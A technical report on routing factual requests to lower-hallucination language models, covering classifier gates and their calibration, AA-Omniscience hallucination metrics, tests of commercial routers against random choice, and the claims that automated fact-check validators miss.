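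Withholding one question dataset may still be too easy a test, because other question datasets resemble it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) studied question-answering models rather than gates, and found that most models trained on other datasets relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. Withholding several similar datasets together would be safer.

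A simple extra test is to train a classifier on just the first word of each prompt and whether it contains a question mark. If it scores 90%, the test set mostly measures style. Verma recommends such baselines for news. Matched pairs are another option. *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, a safety classifier, is trained on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. For a factual gate, a pair might be "When did Marie Curie discover radium?" and "Write a story in which Marie Curie discovers radium".

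Testing the classifier still requires a random sample of the company's own requests, with the earlier messages included. Public conversations are a weaker substitute, because people may share the exchanges they found successful or entertaining. The sample also has to be large. If 10% of requests are factual, 1,000 requests contain only about 100 factual ones, and a measured recall of 96% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

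People then have to label the sample, and they won't always agree. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of requests on which two people agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each labels 60% of requests as factual, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A kappa of 0.80 then means they agree on about 90% of requests. Ceron and colleagues' labellers averaged 0.80 across the five categories. Agreement on whether a query was factual or analytical was only 0.62, on a similar scale for three labellers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also reports limited agreement on query types, with a reliability of 0.566, though this comes from only 30 items.

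If careful people disagree on one request in ten, a gate that matches one person's labels 96% of the time has partly learned that person's labelling habits. The company should report the disputed requests separately and decide how the gate should handle them.

The gate's probabilities need testing too. If they are well calibrated, about 90% of the requests that score 0.9 are factual. But a gate trained on equal numbers of each label will be miscalibrated on traffic with a different mix. To correct a score, the operator can convert it to odds and multiply by *π* ÷ (1 − *π*), where *π* is the share of requests that are factual. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 10% of requests are factual, the corrected odds are 9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or 1 to 1, so the corrected probability is 50%. This assumes that the scores were accurate on the balanced data and that the requests within each class haven't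 changed in style.

Verma shows why the two effects need to be measured separately. On new topics, the news classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Most of that loss came from a different mix of real and fake articles and a threshold that no longer suited that mix. With the original mix restored, F1 was 0.94. An operator can often fix a bad threshold with little effort, but a classifier that can no longer separate the classes needs new training data.

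vLLM Semantic Router lists the calibration of its confidence scores and thresholds as work still to do. The router also discards some of this information. Operators can have it rank matching rules by confidence, but Liu and colleagues then count every positive result from a two-label classifier as 1.0. A request that barely passes Sentinel's threshold therefore counts as much as a certain one, although Sentinel's page recommends treating the score as a soft signal.

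Finally, errors need to be weighted by the harm they do. Suppose one gate misses 26 questions about films and another misses 10 about drug interactions. The second has better recall, but if a wrong answer about drugs does 20 times as much harm, its misses have a weighted total of 200, against 26 for the first. The weighting matters because more than a third of the information-seeking queries that Ceron and colleagues studied were in sensitive areas such as health, money and law.

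The same weights determine the threshold. Under the rule given earlier for validators, Sentinel's default of 0.6 makes sense only if a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a miss. For most services a miss is worse, because it can leave a false claim unchecked, while a false alarm wastes a little time and money. Sentinel's page does recommend cautious thresholds for finance, health care and law, though.

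A company also needs to test the whole router, because badly written rules can send a correctly labelled request to the wrong model. In July 2026, vLLM Semantic Router did not yet have a tool to compare the chosen model with the expected one for each request, but it had received a feature request for one (vLLM Semantic Router, 2026).

### Classifiers for retrieval and for claims

Two older kinds of classifier do related jobs. The first decides whether a system should look something up before it answers. Adaptive-RAG (2024) sorts questions into those that need no search, one search or several. *R²Adapter* (2026) chooses between ordinary document search and a slower search through a graph of linked facts. It learns from 11,975 questions, each labelled with the method that suits it better. A program that always chose ordinary search would be right for 87% of the test questions.

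Nikolaev, Ionov and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier in DeepPavlov 1.1, an open-source toolkit, that identifies questions whose answers do not change over time, so that they can skip the search. "What is the capital of France?" would skip the search in DeepPavlov but go to the fact-checking path in vLLM's router. Both labels are right for their purpose, because DeepPavlov's classifier is meant to avoid unnecessary searches, while Sentinel is meant to identify every request that depends on facts. A company that used a retrieval classifier to decide which requests need fact-checking would leave some factual answers unchecked.

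The second kind of classifier identifies claims worth checking. It began in journalism, where programs such as ClaimBuster pick out sentences from political debates and news for fact-checkers. Most of the training data is in English, and performance often drops in other languages.

These classifiers take statements as input, so they can work on the answer instead of the request, which resolves several of the hard cases. In a poem about Curie, the system can check "born in Warsaw" and skip a line comparing her hands to candles. A biography written in response to "And her husband?" contains claims however the request is worded. Ceron and colleagues evaluate chatbots with Loki, a fact-checking program that searches for evidence only on the claims worth checking. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, also extracts claims from the answer, with an instruction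 to prefer recall over precision.

A validator could look for checkable claims in the answer and skip the slower steps if it finds none, so it doesn't strictly need to classify the request first. A router has to rely on the request because it must pick a model before there is an answer.

### Fact-seeking intent or risk of error

Sentinel predicts whether a user is seeking facts. An operator cares more about whether the answer will be wrong, and a prediction of that would often differ from Sentinel's. For example, Sentinel flags a question about the capital of France, which nearly every model answers correctly, but doesn't flag a request for code that uses an obscure library, which models are more likely to get wrong.

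DRIFT's probe, by contrast, predicts whether the default model will answer correctly. A router helps only if another model does better, so this is not quite the right target either. Under the routing rule described earlier, switching is worthwhile only if the gain in quality justifies the extra cost. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Question | Default model errs | Alternative errs | Gain from switching |
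|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| An unpublished birthday | 95% | 95% | None |
| A rarely discussed drug interaction | 20% | 8% | 12 points |

A gate based on intent would send all three questions to the alternative. A gate based on risk would send the last two, but only the drug question would benefit from the switch. The system should abstain on the birthday question.

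Classifying requests by intent has practical advantages, however. A person can label a request by reading it, without collecting and marking any model's answers. The labels stay valid when a provider updates its model, and an operator can see why a request got its label. Routers trained on marked answers can also learn to route by a query's source instead of its difficulty. A reasonable compromise is to use intent to decide which requests need evidence and checking, and to use error estimates to choose between models only where the company has enough marked answers.

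vLLM Semantic Router's feature request (2026) proposes getting those estimates from HaluGate itself. The router would record how often HaluGate flags each model in each subject, then use that record to choose models. This would cost much less than marking answers by hand, but the record would inherit the gate's blind spots. Since HaluGate skips requests that Sentinel labels as non-factual, the record would contain almost nothing on code. The company could reduce this problem by also checking a small random sample of the answers that Sentinel lets pass, which would show how many factual requests the gate misses.

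## Is there a lower-hallucination model to send factual queries to?

Even a gate that recognises every factual query helps only if another available model makes fewer false statements than the default one. The model with the lowest published hallucination rate may be one that hardly answers any questions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and kept those hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Each question has one short answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal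 place.

Models answer without search or documents. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the answers into four groups. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three scores are

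accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it does not measure how often the model is wrong overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 10 correctly and 9 wrongly, and declines the other 81, has a rate of 10%, although almost half of its answers are wrong.

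The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers and 10 wrong ones and declines 30 questions, for a rate of 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate doubles to 50%.

### The scores in December 2026

The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), drops questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% were unattempted or only partially correct. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get fully right, was therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%.

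Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, had the lowest rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis' summary names only the top three configurations on each measure, but that is enough to set a limit on Carbon's accuracy. All three of the top net scores belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64, so Carbon's score cannot be higher than that. If *A* is its accuracy, its share of wrong answers is 0.04 × (1 − *A*), and

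*A* − 0.04 × (1 − *A*) ≤ 0.64

Carbon's accuracy was at most about 65%. It therefore gave wrong answers to between 1.4% and 4% of the questions and declined or only partially answered at least a third of them. It clearly made fewer errors than Fable, but also gave at least 14 fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model from Liquid AI, had the third-lowest rate, 8%. Small models rarely answer expert questions correctly. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* gives results on the original test for two larger Liquid AI models. Accuracy rose only from 7.3% in the older model to 8.7% in the newer one, while the hallucination rate fell from 93% to 37%. The newer model abstained far more often, but about 79% of the answers it gave were wrong.

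The table compares the three models per 100 questions. Carbon's exact accuracy is uncertain, so it appears twice, at its highest possible accuracy and at an assumed 40%. The LFM3-1.7B row assumes 8% accuracy, which is probably generous.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
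| Gemini 4 Carbon, at most | 65 | 1.4 | 33.6 | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 40% accurate | 40 | 2.4 | 57.6 | 4% | 6% |
| LFM3-1.7B, if 8% accurate | 8 | 7.4 | 84.6 | 8% | 48% |

A router that ranked models by hallucination rate alone would choose LFM3-1.7B over Fable. Its users would get answers to about one question in six, and nearly half of those answers would be wrong.

### Weighing errors against missing answers

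The net score adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point for each error. But an operator can choose any penalty, as with the scoring rule described earlier. The next table applies three penalties to the counts above.

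| Policy | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at most | 64 | 61 | 52 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 40% accurate | 38 | 33 | 18 |
| LFM3-1.7B, if 8% accurate | 1 | −14 | −59 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fable is the best choice for a trivia game, where errors do little harm. Carbon is the best choice for drug doses, even if its accuracy is 40%. Between these extremes, the choice depends on Carbon's accuracy. Carbon is the better choice once the penalty for an error exceeds about 1.3 if its accuracy is 65%, or about 4 if its accuracy is 40%. LFM3-1.7B is never the best choice, because Fable beats it when the penalty is small and declining every question beats it when the penalty is large.

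These scores are calculated as if an abstention leaves the user with nothing. A cautious model is more useful if the system responds to an abstention by searching or by asking another model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model with only 16% accuracy but a low hallucination rate, could suit systems with tools because it can identify when to pass a question on.

An operator can also make a model more cautious, for example with the self-check described earlier. The operator should therefore compare Carbon with both Fable at its default settings and a version of Fable that abstains more often. A second model is worth adding only if it gives fewer wrong answers than the more cautious Fable for the same number of correct ones.

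AA-Omniscience results are not enough to make that choice for a particular service. The benchmark's questions are much harder than most users' questions, so error rates in use should be lower. The questions are all in English and need only a short answer from memory, so the results do not show how often a model misreports a search result or adds a false detail to a long reply. HalluHard found quite different hallucination rates for models with and without search.

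### How quickly the rankings change

The model with the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience has changed several times since the test began. In the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus, both at 48%. The paper gives Haiku's rate as 26%, while the announcement gives both 26% and 28%.

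| Date | Lowest rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% |
| About April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 17% |
| Autumn 2026, before version 1.1 | MiniCPM5-1B | 1% |
| December 2026, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% |

In about April, when Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, so the most accurate model was again not the one that hallucinated least. In autumn, the model with the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' scoreboard was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Like LFM3-1.7B, it probably got its low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. The questions also changed in version 1.1, which may explain part of the last change in the table.

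A scoreboard can contain errors too. Around March 2026, Artificial Analysis showed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which would mean that the model gave no wrong answers. Its rate at launch was 48%, so the zero is probably a data error. A router that updated itself from the scoreboard would have sent every factual query to that model.

Haiku's first place shows why the counts matter even among well-known models. The table gives approximate counts per 100 questions for November 2025, calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues report.

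| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |

Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers of the four, but it was wrong more often than it was right. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. An operator choosing between those two could have reduced errors by sending factual queries to Grok 4, without getting fewer correct answers.

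The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead by net score soon afterwards with 13, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. Its hallucination rate remained high. Fable has since scored 67 on a harder set of questions, which shows how much the best models have improved.

A routing rule that names a model therefore needs regular retesting. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the test questions, and across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991. An operator can use the public questions to test its own prompts and reasoning settings, as long as developers have not trained their models on those questions.

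### Rankings by domain

Different models can also lead in different subjects. In November 2025, the best net scores by domain were as follows:

| Domain | Best model |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

Smaller models' rankings also varied by subject. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that companies should choose a model for the subject they need instead of taking the overall leader.

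This supports routing by subject, but a ranking doesn't show how much an operator would gain by doing so. If two models' net scores in health differ by one point, switching between them makes little difference. The rankings also use the net score, so the top model in a domain may not give the fewest wrong answers there.

The original public set has 600 questions, an average of 100 per domain, which is too few to settle this. If a model gets 20 of 100 wrong, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences an operator would want to detect. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the public set for results by domain. A company that wants to route by subject needs several hundred marked questions for each subject.

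### Six commercial routers against random choice

Several companies sell routers meant to pick the right model for each request. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings. They sent each router 800 questions from benchmarks in eight categories, including coding, mathematics, general knowledge and office work, recorded which model the router chose, then generated and marked that model's answer themselves.

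They compared each router with a policy that picks between two models at random, in proportions that match the router's average cost. Suppose one model costs $5 per 1,000 questions and another costs $125. Sending a random 20% of questions to the expensive model would then cost $29 per 1,000. Choosing a model based on the question helps only if a router that also costs $29 answers more questions correctly than this random policy.

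The two models were Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the 26 models in the study, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was only 1.6 points less accurate and cost 96% less. The table shows each router's best setting.

| Router | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Points above or below random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Nadir | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
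| OpenRouter | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Azure Model Router | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 |
| OrcaRouter | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 |

None of the routers did better than choosing a model at random, and only vLLM's router was close enough that the difference could be due to chance. That router also had the advantage of Wang and colleagues' own training data, which showed how accurate each model was in each category. They did not test the router's label for factual queries.

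The comparison is somewhat unfair to routers whose rosters did not yet include Gemini 3.7 Flash, so Wang and colleagues repeated it with pairs of models that each router had available. Five settings then performed about as well as random choice, and the rest did worse.

Earlier benchmarks had similarly discouraging results. According to Wang and colleagues, none of the trained routers in the original RouterBench study beat randomly mixing efficient models. LLMRouterBench, which covers 33 models, found that routers did little better than a rule that sends each dataset to the model that does best on it. These two benchmarks and RouterArena score routers on cost and accuracy, which Wang and colleagues believe is part of the problem.

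### Four patterns in the routers' choices

**Difficulty blindness.** The routers hardly took account of how difficult a question was. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing pairs of questions that differed both in difficulty and in the ability of the chosen model:

*γ* = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of pairs in which the harder question went to the stronger model, and *D* is the number in which it went to the weaker one. The highest-scoring router reached 0.18, which means it sent the harder question to the stronger model in only 59% of pairs.

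The usual way of scoring gives routers little reason to do better. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, the gain in accuracy from sending a question of difficulty *d* to a stronger model is

*σ*(*θ*₁ − *d*) − *σ*(*θ*₂ − *d*)

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the abilities of the strong and weak models, and *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) converts ability minus difficulty into a probability of success. If the abilities are 2 and 0, the gain is 46 percentage points for a question of difficulty 1. It is only about 4 points for a very easy question (−3) or a very hard one (5), because both models usually succeed on the easy question and fail on the hard one.

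The hardest factual queries may matter most. When neither model can answer correctly, the important difference is whether one of them would abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. Accuracy scores abstentions and wrong answers the same, so a router trained on it gets no signal about that difference.

Wang and colleagues propose rewarding routers for sending the hardest questions to the stronger model, assuming that users would want it to try. They present this as an optional design choice. It suits difficult programming tasks better than questions whose answers can't be found, because a strong model that guesses at those may only produce a more convincing falsehood.

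Questions that need long answers tend to be harder, but in five settings the routers tended to send them to cheaper models. A long answer from an expensive model costs more than a short one, while each correct answer counts the same. In one test with a much weaker cheap model, Wang and colleagues sent a fifth of the questions to Opus 5. Sending the fifth with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as sending the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower.

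This could be a problem for factual queries, because such a router would tend to send "What is the capital of France?" to the expensive model and a request for a biography to the cheaper one, even though the biography contains many more claims that could be false.

**Semantic matching.** Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one dataset to the same model. If the mathematics questions in the training data are hard, such a router may learn to send even simple sums to an expensive model. vLLM's router showed this pattern most strongly, because Wang and colleagues configured it to choose by category. It also came closest to random choice, so routing by category is not necessarily worse than the alternatives.

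Many rosters include models that are worse value than the available alternatives. OrcaRouter spread the test questions over 96 models. Wang and colleagues calculated how well a router could do if it knew the true difficulty of every question and always sent harder questions to more capable models. Even with such a router, a roster of two models was at most one point less accurate than the best larger roster.

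They also built a router that avoids all four patterns. It chooses between Flash and Opus 5 using a difficulty predictor adapted from the activation-based method of Varshney and colleagues. The router was no more accurate than choosing randomly between them at the same cost, because Flash was already almost as accurate as Opus. The predictor also did much worse on categories of question left out of its training data, where the correlation between predicted and true difficulty fell from 0.59 to 0.12.

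### Do models specialise?

Routing by subject makes most sense if models of similar overall ability are good at different things. Wang and colleagues tested for this with two statistical models. The simpler one gives each language model a single ability and each question a single difficulty, so the probability of a correct answer is *σ*(*θᵢ* − *dⱼ*). The other adds a term for specialisation:

*σ*(*θᵢ* − *dⱼ* + *pᵢ* · *fⱼ*)

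The list of numbers *pᵢ* describes the strengths of model *i*, and *fⱼ* describes the features of question *j*. If models specialise, the extra term should improve the predictions considerably.

It improved them only slightly. With eight features, the average prediction error (negative log-likelihood) fell from 0.27 to 0.24, which means the typical probability that the statistical model gave to the actual result rose from about 76% to 79%. The test also gave the statistical model an advantage, because it estimated a question's features partly from how other models had answered it, which a router could not know in advance.

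This seems to conflict with the finding of Varshney and colleagues that leading models often fail on different questions. But models can fail on different questions without any specialisation, if the stronger ones answer questions that the weaker ones cannot. An operator could then get most of the benefit by using the stronger model for every question. The small gain from routing in their newer pool fits this explanation.

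Specialisation may still matter in some cases. On SPROUT, an older collection of answers from 13 models, choosing a model by a question's dataset worked better than choosing by its difficulty. Wang and colleagues accept that specialisation can matter when a router chooses among several leading models instead of between a cheap one and an expensive one. A company with a model trained for medicine or law should test it on the company's own questions.

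### What accuracy leaves out

Wang and colleagues scored correct answers 1 and all others 0, so "I don't know" scored the same as an invented date. Their finding that commercial routers did not improve accuracy for the money therefore leaves open whether sending factual queries to a more cautious model would reduce hallucinations.

The AA-Omniscience results suggest that sending factual queries to a different model could reduce hallucinations, because Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy but different numbers of wrong answers. A single measure of ability would not show that difference. However, if a model guesses too often in every subject, the operator can avoid using it for factual queries without needing a router that compares models on each question.

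Choosing a model for each question would be worthwhile only if models differed in which subjects they guessed about. Domain rankings by net score hint that they do, but net score combines knowledge with willingness to guess. If models don't differ in this way, a gate that sends all factual questions to the more cautious model would be enough. The gate would be unnecessary if that model also handled stories, code and other requests as well and as cheaply as the default.

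The random-choice test could measure this directly. An operator would mark each answer as correct, wrong or declined, choose a penalty for wrong answers, and compare the router with a random mixture of two good models at the same cost. The test should include more factual questions than Wang and colleagues used. Only 100 of their 800 questions came from the two sets of open factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and another 100 came from multiple-choice knowledge tests. All the questions were in English and stood alone, and each model answered each one only once.

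### Routing by each model's record

A company could also compare models using the answers its own users receive. The vLLM Semantic Router feature request mentioned earlier proposes combining HaluGate's flags into a score for each model in each subject. When the request appeared in July 2026, the router already saved HaluGate's results with its records of past requests but did not combine them into scores.

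The request includes several safeguards:

- The system must not change its choices with confidence when evidence is sparse or old. It requires a minimum number of samples, gives old results less weight and keeps an estimate of uncertainty.
- Each record identifies the exact version of the model and of the list of subjects, so an updated model does not inherit its predecessor's score.
- The reputation can only adjust the choice within limits. It cannot override access controls or safety rules, or add a model that the operator has not approved.
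- The score first runs in a "shadow mode", in which operators can see what it would have changed without affecting users. They can also reverse any change.

The minimum number of samples matters because differences between good models are small. Suppose HaluGate flags 10% of one model's answers and 15% of another's. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 680 checked answers from each model. Across 14 subjects, the system would need nearly 48,000 checked answers for five models, or about 19,000 for two. A small roster therefore makes the records more reliable and the choice simpler. If the rankings change every few months, a service with little traffic may not collect enough results before they are out of date.

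Even a large sample can mislead, because a model that gets the router's hardest medical questions may receive more flags than a weaker model that gets only easy ones. According to the request, a correlation of this kind is not an estimate of what caused the errors, and comparison with fixed baselines is required. The operator could also send a small random share of questions to each model, so that they all get similar questions.

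Unlike AA-Omniscience, the proposed record would show how faithfully each model reports evidence, because HaluGate can compare an answer only with a tool result or document. It would provide little evidence of which model is more often right from memory. A refusal also contains few claims to flag, so a model that refused often could get an excellent reputation, much as LFM3-1.7B has a low hallucination rate. To prevent this, the system would need to record refusals alongside flags.

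A site that lists open-source tasks marks the request as closed and shows no comments or reason, so it is unclear whether the developers built the feature, rejected it or moved the work elsewhere.

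## Which unsupported claims do validators miss?

A record built from a validator's flags leaves out the errors the validator missed. To catch an unsupported claim, the validator has to pick it out of the answer, find evidence, read the relevant passage and reach the right verdict, and it can fail at any of these steps. Suppose it picks out 95% of the unsupported claims, finds the right evidence for 80% of those, and then judges 85% of those correctly. It would flag 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 65%, of the unsupported claims, even though each step works fairly well.

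### Claims with no evidence

HaluGate cannot check a claim that a model makes from memory, such as the wrong birth year for Einstein in vLLM's example. A model with access to documents can still make such claims. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests three commercial systems that search a set of documents before they answer. Their largest source of error was answering from memory when the documents did not contain the answer. The systems did this on 0% to 98% of such questions, depending on each system's policy on when to decline.

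A validator without evidence can still ask a model whether the claim is true, or compare the claim with other answers. Goel and colleagues report how many of the false sentences in FELM several methods found:

| Method | What the claim is compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | Its own knowledge | 24.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | Its own knowledge | 30.4% | 68.1% |
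| GPT-4 with documents | Retrieved text | 39.2% | 62.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | More answers from one model | 54.1% | 41.2% |
| Finch-Zk | Answers from several models | 53.1% | 45.8% |
| Finch-Zk, Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | Answers from several models | 86.7% | 41.5% |

The GPT-4 results date from 2023, and a current model would probably do better. The last row shows how much the results depend on the judge. Claude 4 Sonnet, which assessed all the sentences of an answer in one request, found most of the errors, but nearly six in ten of its flags were wrong. That many false flags might be acceptable in a service that shows warnings, but not in one that blocks answers.

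Checking small pieces of text also helps. When the judge in Finch-Zk compared whole answers instead of sentences, the share of faulty answers it found fell from 53.2% to 31.6%.

### Claims that splitting loses or changes

Some extraction rules exclude certain claims by design. For legal answers, HalluHard instructs the extraction model to take only claims that cite a legal authority. That suits a test whose prompt requires citations, but a company that copied the rule would leave every uncited claim unchecked.

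Extraction can work well within such rules. Fan and colleagues compared their extraction model with two human annotators on ten answers to research questions. The model extracted 128 claims, only one of which did not belong. It missed none of the claims the annotators had found, and it found seven that one or both of them had overlooked.

A claim can also lose its context when a model separates it from the rest of the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a claim about John Smith's support for government regulations that omits which kind the original sentence meant. A validator might find that Smith opposed regulation of AI or health care and wrongly reject the claim.

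Missing context is common in the data that researchers use to test validators. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a language model decide whether a reader could check each one without more context. They discarded about 42% of the examples at this stage. One unusable statement, "This is not considered overpopulation", leaves "this" undefined.

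Splitting can also remove the false part of a claim. Suppose an answer says the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until 1950, although it lost that title in 1930. If the splitting model shortens this to "The Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure", the evidence supports the shortened claim and the validator never checks the wrong date.

If a sentence isn't split into separate claims, the validator may accept all of it because part of it is true. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports this as a recurring error with claims that have several parts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes scoring each retrieved passage against the full claim and counting it as support only if it establishes every part. Another remedy is to split the sentence and rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, but *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that this can add errors.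 For example, if the model replaces "he" with the wrong name, the validator checks a claim that isn't in the answer.

### Search snippets and full documents

HalluHard's judge typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF after each search, whereas SAFE reads only search snippets. The judge can search up to five times if the evidence is insufficient.

In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a 2016 review of leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, for a claim about how they affect a rare particle decay. HalluHard's judge opened the review and found a discussion of this effect. SAFE found only extracts that described a general review, so it rejected the claim. Such missing context explained about half of the cases that HalluHard's judge got right and SAFE got wrong. The rest came from differences in how closely a source had to match a claim's wording.

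Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the labels that their two annotators had settled on:

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's search agent with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All the judges were good at confirming that a source exists. HalluHard's judge came closest to the level of agreement between two people on whether the source supports the claim.

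The test covered only about 120 claims from ten responses, all on research questions. The gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE is about seven claims. The margin of error on the 87.9% is about 6 points either way, and it would be wider if errors cluster within responses. Reading full documents probably helps, but this test cannot show by how much. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with HalluHard's judge on 86% of decisions about whether a claim was supported.

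The sample was small partly because human checking is slow. The annotators had to understand the academic papers first, and the work took them around 10 hours. HalluHard's judge took about as long as OpenAI's search agent and cost about a third as much.

A judge can open a document and still miss the relevant part. HalluHard's software limits the text to the passages most similar to the claim, up to roughly 1,500 words, so the judge may not see a qualification elsewhere in a long paper. When a technical problem blocks access to the source, HalluHard's legal instructions require the judge to record "no hallucination". A benchmark can leave such claims out of its hallucination rate, but a live validator that followed this instruction would pass them.

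### Real sources that do not support the claim

The judge can also open the right source and still accept a claim that the source does not support. In one legal example, a model cited a US trademark case about the product name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule about puns and double meanings in brand names. The case exists, and HalluHard's judge accepted it as support. The human annotator disagreed because the court had discussed only the misspelling, not the general rule.

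HalluHard's judge sometimes made the opposite mistake, rejecting claims that the annotators accepted. For example, it rejected a claim about a psychology book because the model had added sample questions for physics teachers that aren't in the book. The annotators accepted the questions as illustrations of the book's advice. The two annotators also disagreed over how closely the source must match a claim. One wanted the source to use the claim's specific terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. A company has to choose between these standards before it can measure what its validator misses.

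Checking only that a source exists would catch few of these errors. HalluHard counts any claim with a wrong reference as unsupported. On research questions with search, checking references alone would still have caught only about one in eight of GPT-5.2-thinking's unsupported claims and one in four of Claude Opus 4.5's.

Such errors are rarer on easier questions. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, about 2% of each document-based system's answers were wrong even though the system had returned sources.

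### Passages the validator never reads

Liu, He and colleagues tested their long-document validator and one limited to 8,000 tokens on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports. Half of the answers contained planted errors.

| | 32,000-token validator | 8,000-token validator |
|---|---|---|
| Documents cut short | 0% | 95% |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Reading the whole document clearly helped, but the longer validator still missed 45% of the planted errors. Its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

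Liu, He and colleagues attribute the shorter-context validator's low recall to the evidence cut from its input, but that may not be the whole explanation. A planted error has no support anywhere in the document, so hiding half the document should make a strict validator flag more claims, not fewer. The validator may tend to pass claims it cannot match to any text, or the cut may have removed part of the answer. Either problem would let errors through, so an operator should test how a validator handles input that is too long.

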